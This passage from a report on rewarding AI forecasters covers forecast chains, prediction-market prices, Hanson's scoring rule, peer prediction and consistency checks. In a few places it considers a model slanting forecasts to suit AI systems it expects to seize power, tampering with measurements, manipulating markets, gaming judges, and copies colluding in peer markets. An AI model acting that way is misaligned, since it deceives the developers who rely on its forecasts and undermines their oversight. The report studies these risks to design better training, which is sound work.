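Other errors enter the chain only once. If the model doesn't know enough to forecast the election well and its October forecast is 10 points too high, the earlier forecasts inherit that error without adding to it. The same is true of a mistaken belief that every forecaster in the chain shares.

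Arun expects training to correct the compounding kind of bias quickly, because every step produces a visible error. On average, the August forecasts are higher than the September ones, and the September ones are higher than the October ones. With the variances in the earlier example, detecting an average error of 0.02 would take about 440 questions for the August step and 200 for the September step. The October step would take about 4,100, because its target is a real outcome, which includes most of the luck. Training doesn't have to wait for statistical significance, but judging by these figures, it would probably make the forecasts consistent with each other long before it made the October forecasts match real outcomes on average.

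A chain could also expose some errors early. If a model's forecasts of AI progress kept rising from month to month, the low early forecasts would lose reward before any of the questions resolved. An error that stayed the same every month would go undetected until the questions resolved.

### What the method needs

The last forecast in the chain needs to be scored against the true outcome. Otherwise a model could answer 90% to every question on every date and never be penalised, because each forecast would match the next. This limits the method's use for the tax credit, whose effect nobody will observe directly. The developer would have to score the last forecast against economists' estimates, and the model would learn to predict those estimates, including their errors, at every date in the chain.

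The developers must also still be in control of the rewards when the question resolves. Arun considers forecasts of whether AI systems will seize power. A model might expect those systems to give out the final reward, and so give answers that suit them. He suggests asking instead about warning signs that would resolve well before a takeover. Chains of forecasts also share two problems with every other method: forecasts can influence events, and models can tamper with the measurements.

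A promise of later scoring will influence a reward-seeker only if the model believes it. A model that suspects a test, or doubts that anyone will deliver the reward in September, has no reason to stop writing for the judge it expects today. The o3 results are encouraging in one respect, because they show that changing a model's beliefs about the grader can change its behaviour a great deal. But Højmark and colleagues instilled those beliefs through training, partly because a capable model may suspect that a preference stated in its prompt is a test, and they give examples of models doing so.

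A developer could earn credibility by repeatedly keeping such promises. Arun thinks the method might work almost as well if the model believed it would be rewarded only some of the time, in which case the developer wouldn't have to complete every chain.

Explaining the scoring rules would not help with a model that wants to please people as an end in itself. If the user supports one of the candidates and the model cares about the user's reaction, a promise to score its forecast in September gives it no new reason to be accurate, because the reward was never its aim. Arun acknowledges this limit and points out that Requiem's behaviour in the story would also fit such a model. Training on the chain could still weaken the habit by penalising flattering forecasts that later ones contradict.

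### Objections and an available test

Readers of the proposal asked why developers shouldn't use retrospective training instead, with an older model if they need more than a few months of past events. This is a strong objection for the August election forecast, because a three-month horizon is short enough for retrospective training. The chain becomes more attractive for questions that take years, but compounding bias and the need for a distant final outcome are also most serious for those questions.

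Another reader questioned whether the goal is desirable at all. A model that doesn't plan far ahead may be safer for that reason, and chaining its forecasts makes it part of a system that does. The model would still be rewarded only for the next step, so the method need not give it long-term aims. But people or other AI systems could use its forecasts to make long-term plans. Arun also warns against training another AI to obtain favourable forecasts from the chain, because that AI could learn to manipulate whatever the forecasts are about.

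Arun argues for the proposal but reports no experiment. A developer could run a first test without waiting for future events by taking three-month questions that have already resolved, showing a model dated news one month at a time, and training one copy on the chain, one on the final outcomes and one on a judge's ratings. Comparing their three-month forecasts would show how much accuracy the chain loses by relying on the model's own later forecasts. To test the claim about motives, the developer could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to convince one copy that outcomes decide the reward for long forecasts and another that a judge does. If the first copy forecast distant events more accurately than the second, Requiem would have some experimental support.

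## Prediction market prices as an early reward

Recursive forecasting relies on the model's own later forecasts, but a prediction market can supply later forecasts from other people. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts on events that may be months or years away, and anyone can see the current price.

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning expects a contract on that win to pay 60 cents on average, so they have reason to buy it at 50 cents. Such buyers push the price up, and people who think the chance is below 50% push it down by buying the opposite contract. People therefore read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

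Developers can reward a forecast for being close to the market price, either on the day of the forecast or some weeks later. They can also let the model trade and reward its profit. Either reward could arrive before a training run ends in March 2027, even if the question is about an election that October.

### A trade under Hanson's scoring rule

A market design by the economist Robin Hanson shows how trading relates to proper scoring. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes an automated market maker that always quotes a probability, which anyone may change. A trader who changes it from p to p′ receives, once the event resolves,

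b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not,

where b sets the size of the stakes. This is the log score of the new forecast minus the log score of the previous one, multiplied by b. Suppose b is $100 and the market opens at 50%:

| Trade | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana raises the forecast from 50% to 60% | +$18.2 | −$22.3 |
| Ben raises it from 60% to 80% | +$28.8 | −$69.3 |
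| Both together | +$47.0 | −$91.6 |

If the true chance is 60%, Ana has improved the forecast and expects to gain 0.6 × 18.2 − 0.4 × 22.3 = $2.0. Ben has made it worse and expects to lose about $10. Each trader earns money only by improving on the previous forecast.

A sponsor covers the traders' winnings. The total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the scores of the forecasts in between cancel out. In a market that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69 here, however many people trade. The market also works with a single trader, when it becomes an ordinary scoring rule, as Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) explains. A developer could therefore sponsor a market on a question that nobody else trades.

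A training run could use the same formula as a reward. The model can't change the previous forecast's score, so it still does best by reporting its honest probability when that score is subtracted. But the reward depends on the outcome, so it arrives only at resolution. A developer who wants to reward the model earlier has to use the market price.

### Less noise, but the crowd's errors

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance and the market price is 65 cents. A model rewarded for closeness to the price learns to forecast 65%, an error of five points. Outcomes don't have this bias, but each is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average of n outcomes from similar questions has a variance of 0.24/n, which equals the price's squared error, 0.05², when n is 96. If the market makes the same five-point error every time, the price is more accurate than the average outcome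 when there are fewer than about 96 similar questions.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation, and recommends using market prices as the reward for rare kinds of events and outcomes for common ones. Sometimes a price from partway to the resolution works better than either. For a question about a rocket launch, a price taken after the first tests reflects their results, which earlier traders had to guess, but not the luck of the launch itself.

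The date of the price also determines what a model can learn. A model rewarded for closeness to today's price can do no better than copy it, so the reward gives no reason to improve on the market. If the reward is instead closeness to next month's price, the best strategy is to predict that price, and the model can score higher by using evidence that traders have missed. This works like Arun's chain, with traders supplying the later forecasts.

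Market prices are hard to beat as forecasts. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) tested models trained to predict a market's outcome from its trading history. It used 120 resolved markets, each observed after 20% of the trading, after 50%, and a day before settlement. The latest price had a better Brier score and log score than every model.

### Models trained on prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford master's thesis, trained small Qwen models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Each model read an AI-written summary of the news and gave a probability p. If the market price was m, the reward was

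m × ln p + (1 − m) × ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals m. Levy used the last 128 questions as the test, before the models had trained on them.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained by Levy | −0.62 | |

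The untrained Qwen models scored below −0.69, the score for answering 50% to every question. After training, all three sizes scored better than the much larger Claude model, but Claude improved more than they did when given longer summaries. The test measured how close forecasts were to the market price rather than to what happened, so a model that reproduced the crowd's mistakes got full credit for them.

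Levy chose market prices as the reward after an experiment with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A model rewarded for being close to the answer got about 75% of the problems right. Another was rewarded using a random "resolution", which was 100 with a probability equal to the answer in percent and 0 otherwise. It got about 65% right, no better than the roughly 67.5% scored by a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. An attempt to train on the outcomes of real questions also failed, because the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

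This result overstates the case against training on outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using the version of GRPO that divides rewards by their spread, and says this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. Several of the retrospective training systems also learned well from the outcomes of thousands of questions. Levy's result still shows that a model can learn something from prices on only a few hundred questions.

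Developers can also mix the two. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, forecast whether announced company takeovers would go through. The target company's share price implies a probability. If the offer is $100 a share, the share would fall to $70 without the deal, and it now trades at $94, the implied chance of success is (94 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 80%. Jajal and colleagues trained GPT-4o to match this target for the probability of failure:

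target = α × (1 − m) + (1 − α) × outcome

Here m is the market's implied chance of success a week after the forecast date, and the outcome is 1 if the deal fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α starts at 0.3 and shrinks to zero as the deal nears resolution. With m at 80%, the initial target is 0.76 for a deal that later fails and 0.06 for one that succeeds.

If the price is right on average, so is the training target, which mixes the price with the outcome. At α = 0.3, the price has a weight of 0.3 and the outcome 0.7, so the target's variance is 0.7² = 0.49 times that of the outcome. If the price is ten percentage points off, the target is off by only three. On 404 later deals, the trained system had a Brier score of 0.151 when failures and successes counted equally. Without the price in the target, the score worsened to 0.181. The market's probabilities, after a statistical correction,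 scored 0.199.

The equal weighting matters because only about 14% of the test deals failed, so each failure counted about six times as much as a success. This helps a forecaster that leans towards predicting failure, and the training had also oversampled failed deals. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn from prices without just copying them, since its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's.

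### A 20% gain in ten years

All these markets resolve within months or a few years. Prices are less reliable for distant events because traders have to tie up money until the outcome. Suppose a trader knows that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 60. Buying it brings an expected gain of 20%, which is a large return if the contract resolves tomorrow but only about 1.8% a year if it resolves in ten years. Over those ten years, the same 50 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to 74 cents, so the trader doesn't buy the contract and the wrong price can persist.

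At that interest rate, someone who knows that the true chance is 60% has reason to buy the contract only below about 41 cents (60 divided by 1.04¹⁰). The opposite contract has a 40% chance of paying out, so it is worth buying only below about 27 cents, which corresponds to a price above 73 cents for the original. Between 41 and 73 cents, this person has no reason to buy either side, so training with the price as the target could penalise the accurate forecast for years.

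Prices also tend to be too close to 50 cents when resolution is far away. Betting against an event priced at 5 cents ties up 95 cents to win 5, while betting on it ties up only 5, so the traders who could correct an inflated price give up the most by waiting. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in real trades. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before resolution, but further ahead they were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. In markets with more than 100 days to run, the errors at prices of 20 and 80 cents were between 4.7 and 10.9 points.

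Polymarket's question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" shows the effect. Gebele and Matthes report in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) that the "no" contract traded at around 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming within the year. The 4-cent discount is also roughly what a buyer would want for locking up money until settlement, since paying 96 cents for a certain dollar earns 4.2%.

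Gebele and Matthes therefore treat a price as the event's probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. They estimated the discount from contracts that traders treated as nearly certain. Pricing errors on these contracts grew with time to settlement, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that growth. A developer could apply the same correction before using prices as targets, but the correction adds no information about the event. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it improved the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

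The exchanges have responded by paying interest on money held in contracts. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. With 4% interest, the underpriced ten-year contract would earn nearly 6% a year on average, more than the savings account. But the buyer may lose the whole stake, and US shares have historically returned about 10% a year.

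In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the idea in 400 simulated markets because too few long-running markets had resolved since the exchanges began paying interest. In each market, ten traders run by GPT-5.2 could buy contracts or invest elsewhere. The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw its own sample of 200 random draws with that probability.

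| Time to resolution | Interest on contracts | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 17% |
| 2 years | Yes | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, while an economic model of the same setting predicted about 6. Interest removed about 83% of this increase. The result is encouraging, but the traders had good evidence from the start, which real traders rarely have two years ahead. Gebele and Matthes point out that if only some contracts in a real market pay interest, traders can hold both sides of those contracts and earn the interest without forecasting, which may draw money away from the other contracts. They have not yet seen a clear sign of this.

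Interest doesn't help if a market has no outcome to pay out on, as with the effect of the tax credit. However, economists have designed markets that settle without an outcome, and conditional markets that pay out only if a policy is adopted.

### Paid for other people's opinions

A trader can profit before the outcome is known. In the example of Hanson's market, Ana's move from 50% to 60% amounts to buying about 40.5 contracts for $22.3. After Ben raises the forecast to 80%, she can sell them back for $31.0, a profit of $8.7 whatever the outcome. If the true chance was 60%, her profit would come from Ben's error.

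A training run that ends in March has the same problem with an October election, because it has to value the model's contracts at the March price. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, contracts cost 60 cents now, and the model expects a persuasive but mistaken article to push the price to 70 cents by March. The model then earns 10 cents on each contract it buys by predicting what will look plausible to traders. A reward for closeness to the March price has the same flaw, since the highest-scoring forecast would be 70%.

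Traders have one advantage over most judges, because they lose money when they are wrong and others can profit by correcting their mistakes. This advantage weakens on distant questions, where the profit may be too small to justify the wait.

*Trading-R1* (2025) uses this kind of reward for shares. The model gives one of five ratings, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and its reward depends on how much the share beats or trails the market over a fixed period. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* also trained models to predict returns, and its 30-billion-parameter model did better on 396 later tasks than every leading general-purpose model tested. For a short-term trade, the later price is the outcome. But if the question is whether a company will still be profitable in ten years, next month's price mostly reflects what other investors think.

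Rewarding profit has one clear advantage over rewarding closeness, which is that a model earns nothing by copying the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* scores forecasts by both their accuracy and the simulated return from trading on them. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* also includes a trading simulation, in which its models made money by betting whenever they disagreed with Polymarket.

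However, profit is a coarse measure of forecasting skill. The trading instructions in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) give Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. At that price, a model that correctly raises its estimate from 50% to 51% can't profit from the improvement, though a proper scoring rule would reward it. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models trade on their own and must also manage a portfolio and time their trades, so a good forecaster can still lose money.

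### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

When ForecastBench takes a question from a prediction market or forecasting platform, it usually shows forecasters the current price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much the forecasters improve on that price. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test by 11 August 2026, 442 had scored significantly worse than the price they were given. None had scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

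The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because the benchmark compares their scores with the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the prompt gave them the price from ten days earlier. When compared with the price they saw, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than someone who copied it.

ForecastBench also ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. It reports results on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

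| Forecast | Index score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price shown | 70.9 |

Rewarding models like these for agreeing with the price would make them more accurate, since their own adjustments to it hurt accuracy more than they helped. But if the price is in the prompt, the model can earn the full reward by copying it, which would teach it nothing useful for questions without a market. Developers would have to hide the price, which is harder if the model reads the news. Levy found the exact price, or a figure close to it, in eight of 1,024 news summaries.

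The opposite problem arises with very good forecasters, because a reward for agreeing with the market price penalises adjustments that improve on it. Two entries may be examples. The superforecasters' median and Cassi AI's system did better than the market by 0.017 and 0.022 Brier points, though neither result is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that they deserve separate consideration because other people had singled them out before the analysis, and on their own they would be significant.

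The Forecasting Research Institute views the market questions more favourably, as the harder test of human-like forecasting. It treats Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters on these questions as evidence that AI has probably caught up. AI could have caught up even if neither it nor the superforecasters clearly beat the market, since the superforecasters also saw the prices. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Matching people who start from the same price is weaker evidence that a model could forecast well where no price exists.

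### Thin, manipulated and automated markets

When a market has few traders, its price may reflect one person's guess or be weeks out of date. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests giving such markets less weight in training, and describes an earlier project by Halawi and colleagues that left them out. A sponsor could attract more traders with Hanson's market maker, but with its liquidity parameter b set to $100, 10,000 training questions could cost up to $693,000.

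Small markets are also cheap to distort. Ben's move from 60% to 80% costs him about $10 on average, which someone might pay to make a candidate look stronger. The usual defence is that anyone who notices can earn about $10 on average by moving the forecast back. Maresca cites research suggesting that political markets can create incentives for manipulation, but an incentive is not evidence that anyone has distorted a price. A developer can remove the model's most direct incentive to distort prices by keeping it out of any market whose price sets its reward. Otherwise, the model could forecast 80% and then buy contracts until the price reached 80%.

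The evidence on markets of AI traders comes from experiments. Prices in Maresca's simulated markets stayed close to the truth, but each trader had independent evidence. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trains language models in simulated markets where every trader is a copy of the same model. Copies that read the same news would tend to make the same mistakes. Under the earlier correction for related questions, 100 traders whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent traders, so their price would be hardly more reliable than a single model's forecast.

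AI systems also write some of the arguments that forecasters read. One question in Levy's thesis was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. An AI wrongly wrote in a summary that the conditions for a "yes" had been met within hours of the ceasefire's announcement. The trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6 cents. The price would have corrected the model in this case because the traders had not relied on the same summary.

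## Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Some questions, such as what effect a tax credit had, may never get an official answer, and a forecast about 2050 won't resolve in time to train any current model. Developers can still score such forecasts by comparing them with other forecasts. Peer prediction rewards a forecaster based on how other people answer the same question. Consistency checks test whether one forecaster's answers to related questions contradict each other. These scores are available the same day, but they don't depend on what actually happens, so forecasters who all make the same mistake can get perfect scores.

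### Paying for agreement

In the simplest form of peer prediction, two forecasters answer the same question and are paid more the closer their answers are. Suppose the public evidence gives a 40% chance that a tax credit has raised investment by at least 2%. One forecaster has also seen an unpublished survey of companies, which raises her estimate to 70%, but she expects the other forecaster to say 40%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the answers, she expects to lose 0.3² = 0.09 by saying 70% and nothing by saying 40%. She therefore does better by withholding the evidence that only she has. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) explain in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that paying for agreement brings out common knowledge instead of people's true beliefs.

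Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once each expects the others to say 0, nobody gains by working harder. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, the only stable answer is 500 million, provided that such modelling leads everyone to the same number.

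A language model rewarded for agreeing with its peers would face the same incentives. It would learn to give the answer its peers can most easily predict, which is approval gaming with a peer as the judge.

### A market that settles on its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's solution is to compare each forecaster with someone who knows more. Their self-resolving market works as follows:

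1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability.
2. After every report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
3. When it stops, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone before them receives a score based on the last report.

The score is

r × ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)),

where q is the forecaster's report, q′ is the report just before it, and r is the last report in the market. This is Hanson's scoring rule for ordinary prediction markets, with the last report in place of the outcome. If α is 2%, a market attracts 50 forecasters on average. With a flat fee for the last ten, about 40 of them get a score.

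For example, a market on whether the tax credit raised investment might open at 50%. Each forecaster has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. The market happens to stop after five reports, and to keep the example short, only the last two forecasters get the flat fee.

| Forecaster | Private evidence | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 70% | 0.27 |
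| 2 | Against | 50% | −0.27 |
| 3 | For | 70% | 0.27 |
| 4 | For | 84% | Flat fee |
| 5 | For | 93% | Flat fee |

Forecaster 2 reports honestly but loses money because most of the later evidence pointed the other way. Her expected gain when she made her report was still 0.09. An honest forecaster's best estimate of the last report is her own current probability, as in recursive forecasting.

A weakness of this method is that the last forecaster also reads the earlier reports, so an earlier forecaster might gain by misleading him. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market opens at 50% and a forecaster's evidence supports 49%. Because she could have received evidence supporting 99%, later forecasters will believe her if she reports 99%. If only one poorly informed person follows her, he will also report about 99%, and her false report will look like an excellent forecast.

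The lie stops paying once enough people with evidence of their own report after her. Suppose each of them again has evidence that is right 70% of the time:

| Informed forecasters who follow | Average payment for an honest 49% | Average payment for a false 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | −0.05 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove in general that if k is large enough, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting while everyone else is honest.

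The proof assumes that the forecasters have a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had seen the same evidence. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent given the truth, so once you know whether the credit worked, you can learn nothing about one person's evidence from another's. Finally, it assumes that there are enough forecasters with reasonably informative evidence, and that they reason perfectly and are indifferent to risk.

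The number of forecasters needed depends mostly on how good their evidence is. There is a proven limit on how far a false report can distort the expected last forecast, and each additional forecaster lowers it. Halving that limit takes about 8 forecasters whose evidence is right 70% of the time, or about 138 whose evidence is right 55% of the time. On a question about the distant future, where most evidence is weak, a market might need hundreds of people.

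Other researchers have questioned the design. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the last trader "extremely powerful" and suggests that people who disagree about fundamentals don't share a prior. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling markets on evidence that outsiders can inspect instead of on "self-referential beliefs". Srinivasan and colleagues themselves suggest averaging several late reports, and say an organiser could also place trusted forecasters at the end.

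### A market of copies

A developer might fill such a market with copies of one AI model, because copies are cheap and always available. Srinivasan and colleagues don't discuss this case, so most of the argument against using copies is an inference from their assumptions.

Copies of a model share a prior, but their evidence is unlikely to be independent. Suppose ten copies read the same article, which on its own supports a forecast of 70%. If each copy treats the article as new evidence, the tenth will report about 99.98%. If the copies account for having all read the same article, they will stay at 70%, and the market will contain no more information than a single copy. No copy will have separate evidence to correct a false report.

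Giving each copy different articles would help, but the copies could still misread them in the same way. If their training text led them all to overrate tax credits, the last report would overrate them too. The market would then reward the copies that shared the error and penalise any copy that had avoided it.

The risk of coordination is partly documented. Srinivasan and colleagues show that their market has equilibria besides honesty, including one where every forecaster gives the same answer regardless of the evidence. They consider it unattractive because everyone scored after the first forecaster earns zero. In a variant that scores each report against the report made a fixed number of steps later, forecasters can earn unlimited payments by alternating between 0% and 100%. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) cites an earlier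 experiment in which small groups of people could collude when the organisers questioned them repeatedly.

Copies would be more inclined to coordinate than people, though this is an inference. A person has little reason to settle for a payment of zero, but copies might gain as a group. If the market opens at 50% and every copy reports an honest 70%, their payments add up to 0.08. If every copy says 100%, the payments add up to 0.69, all of it going to the first copy. Because the copies share one set of weights, a training update that makes one copy's forecasts more extreme affects all of them. Training could therefore reach this result without any copy intending to cooperate. A developer could reduce the risk by ending the market with forecasters from outside the training run, such as people or models from other companies.

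### Two experiments with people

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work, but researchers have tested simpler kinds of peer prediction. In Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the answers of other forecasters with strong track records. The idea is that the best way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to forecast just as carefully.

Their first study used questions with real outcomes so that they could check the results. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.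 The third group entered a lottery that ignored accuracy.

| Who could win $100 | People | Median error, middle estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery winners | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring and outcome-based scoring both did better than the lottery. On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy (p = 0.40). On the second measure, which also counted the high and low estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome-based scoring (p = 0.03).

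This is good evidence that predicting experts can motivate people about as well as predicting events. But the participants were predicting a panel of proven forecasters, so the result might not hold for people or models that only predict one another. Giving prizes to the top five also encourages exaggeration, as in other contests, so the study didn't compare reciprocal scoring with an undistorted proper scoring rule.

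The second study used questions that nobody can fully resolve. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. The teams estimated US deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and under 13 possible policies, including mask mandates, school closures and combinations of measures. Forecasters earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by how many lives each would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

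Karger and colleagues see this convergence as a sign that the method gives stable answers. However, the teams drew on the same kinds of published models and news stories, so they could have made the same mistakes. The forecasts without new policies could later be checked against actual deaths, and they were far too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

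The ranking of policies could still be sound, because it is a separate estimate from the total. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters' top single policy was a three-week stay-at-home order. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although the one in the question was stricter than many real ones.

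An anonymous survey after the tournament measured how much the forecasters had adjusted their answers to match the other team. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

Mandal and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could keep forecasters interested while they waited for outcomes. In October 2018, 891 online workers forecast 18 events over seven days, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would pass $6,500 that Saturday. One group was paid for accuracy at the end, a second was paid daily based on peer prediction, and a third was paid both ways. A fourth was paid for accuracy and also ranked daily based on peer prediction.

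If a scoring method only rewards agreement, people can score well by giving the same forecast on every question. One method fixes this by adding credit when two people's forecasts match on the same question and subtracting credit when their forecasts match on different questions. Two people who say 90% to everything get no net credit, because they agree just as often on different questions as on the same one.

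| Payment | Average final score |
|---|---|
| For accuracy, at the end | 0.725 |
| For peer prediction, daily | 0.720 |
| Both | 0.717 |
| For accuracy, with a daily peer ranking | 0.726 |

The score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Workers who received daily peer payments came back more often and updated their forecasts more, but the groups' average scores don't differ significantly. The averages are also poor, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.75. When Mandal and colleagues combined the workers' forecasts, the two groups with daily peer payments did significantly worse than the others on some kinds of questions. The researchers suspect that daily payments encouraged people to keep changing forecasts on easy questions that needed few updates.

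Mandal and colleagues recommend the daily ranking and expect it to help more with longer forecasts. Despite their paper's title, a seven-day experiment can't show whether the ranking would keep people accurate over years.

### Peer scores for language models

Recent papers apply peer prediction to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction scores as a training reward intended to make models more truthful. It describes the assumption of a common prior as unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method, and proves that honesty can be the best strategy without this assumption if the pool of participants is large and diverse. A pool of copies of one model would share a prior but lack that diversity.

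*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models for the information that their answers share. Suppose two models answer many yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of questions where both say yes, d the share where both say no, and b and c the shares where they disagree in each direction. The reward depends on the square of

ad − bc.

If both models say "yes" on 40% of the questions, both say "no" on 40%, and each is the only one to say "yes" on 10%, this number is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If both always say "yes", it is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so they gain nothing by agreeing on a fixed answer. The paper proves that when the other model is truthful, a model does best by also being truthful, although swapping every "yes" and "no" earns the same reward.

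The proof compares honest and dishonest reports of a model's beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are true. Two copies that always gave identical answers, half yes and half no, would reach the maximum score of 0.25 even if every answer was wrong. A peer score can therefore give a model a reason to report its beliefs honestly, but it can't correct mistaken beliefs that the model shares with its peers.

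### Contradictions between forecasts

Consistency checks don't need other forecasters. If a model gives a 60% chance that a party will win an election and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one forecast must be wrong. A bettor could exploit the contradiction by selling the model a $1 contract on each result, for 60 and 50 cents. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, to measure inconsistency. The researchers generated 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and combined them into 3,000 sets of related questions. A developer can test a model on these sets years before the questions resolve.

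Chandak and colleagues used this dataset to compare OpenForecaster8B, which they had trained on questions generated from news, with the original Qwen3-8B. They ran ten checks and scored violations with both the arbitrage measure and a frequentist measure, which treats inconsistency as a statistical test would. The table shows six of the checks and the overall result. Negative numbers mean that training reduced violations.

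| Check | What it requires | Change, arbitrage | Change, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | −67% | −39% |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than A or B alone | −75% | −42% |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as A or B alone | −12% | +28% |
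| Expected evidence | The forecast for A equals the average of its forecasts with and without B, weighted by the chance of each | −18% | −19% |
| All ten checks | | −15% | −4% |

Violations fell on nine of the ten checks under the arbitrage measure, and only negation got worse. They fell on seven under the frequentist measure. Chandak and colleagues report overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but these figures don't match their detailed results, which give 15% and 4%.

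Oddly, the model got worse on the simplest check while improving on harder ones. The training reward may be part of the reason, because it scored each question separately and so never directly penalized the model for giving an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't add up to 1. The mix of training questions may also have contributed, since most asked for a name or a place and only about 2,000 of the 54,000 were yes-or-no questions. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

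OpenForecaster8B learned from events that resolved by April 2025, but its forecasts of events up to 2028 became somewhat more consistent. Chandak and colleagues mention earlier evidence that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. But that correlation doesn't mean that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested this by adjusting a model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The forecasts became more consistent on the check they were adjusted for, most of all on negation, but their accuracy and their performance on other checks did not reliably improve.

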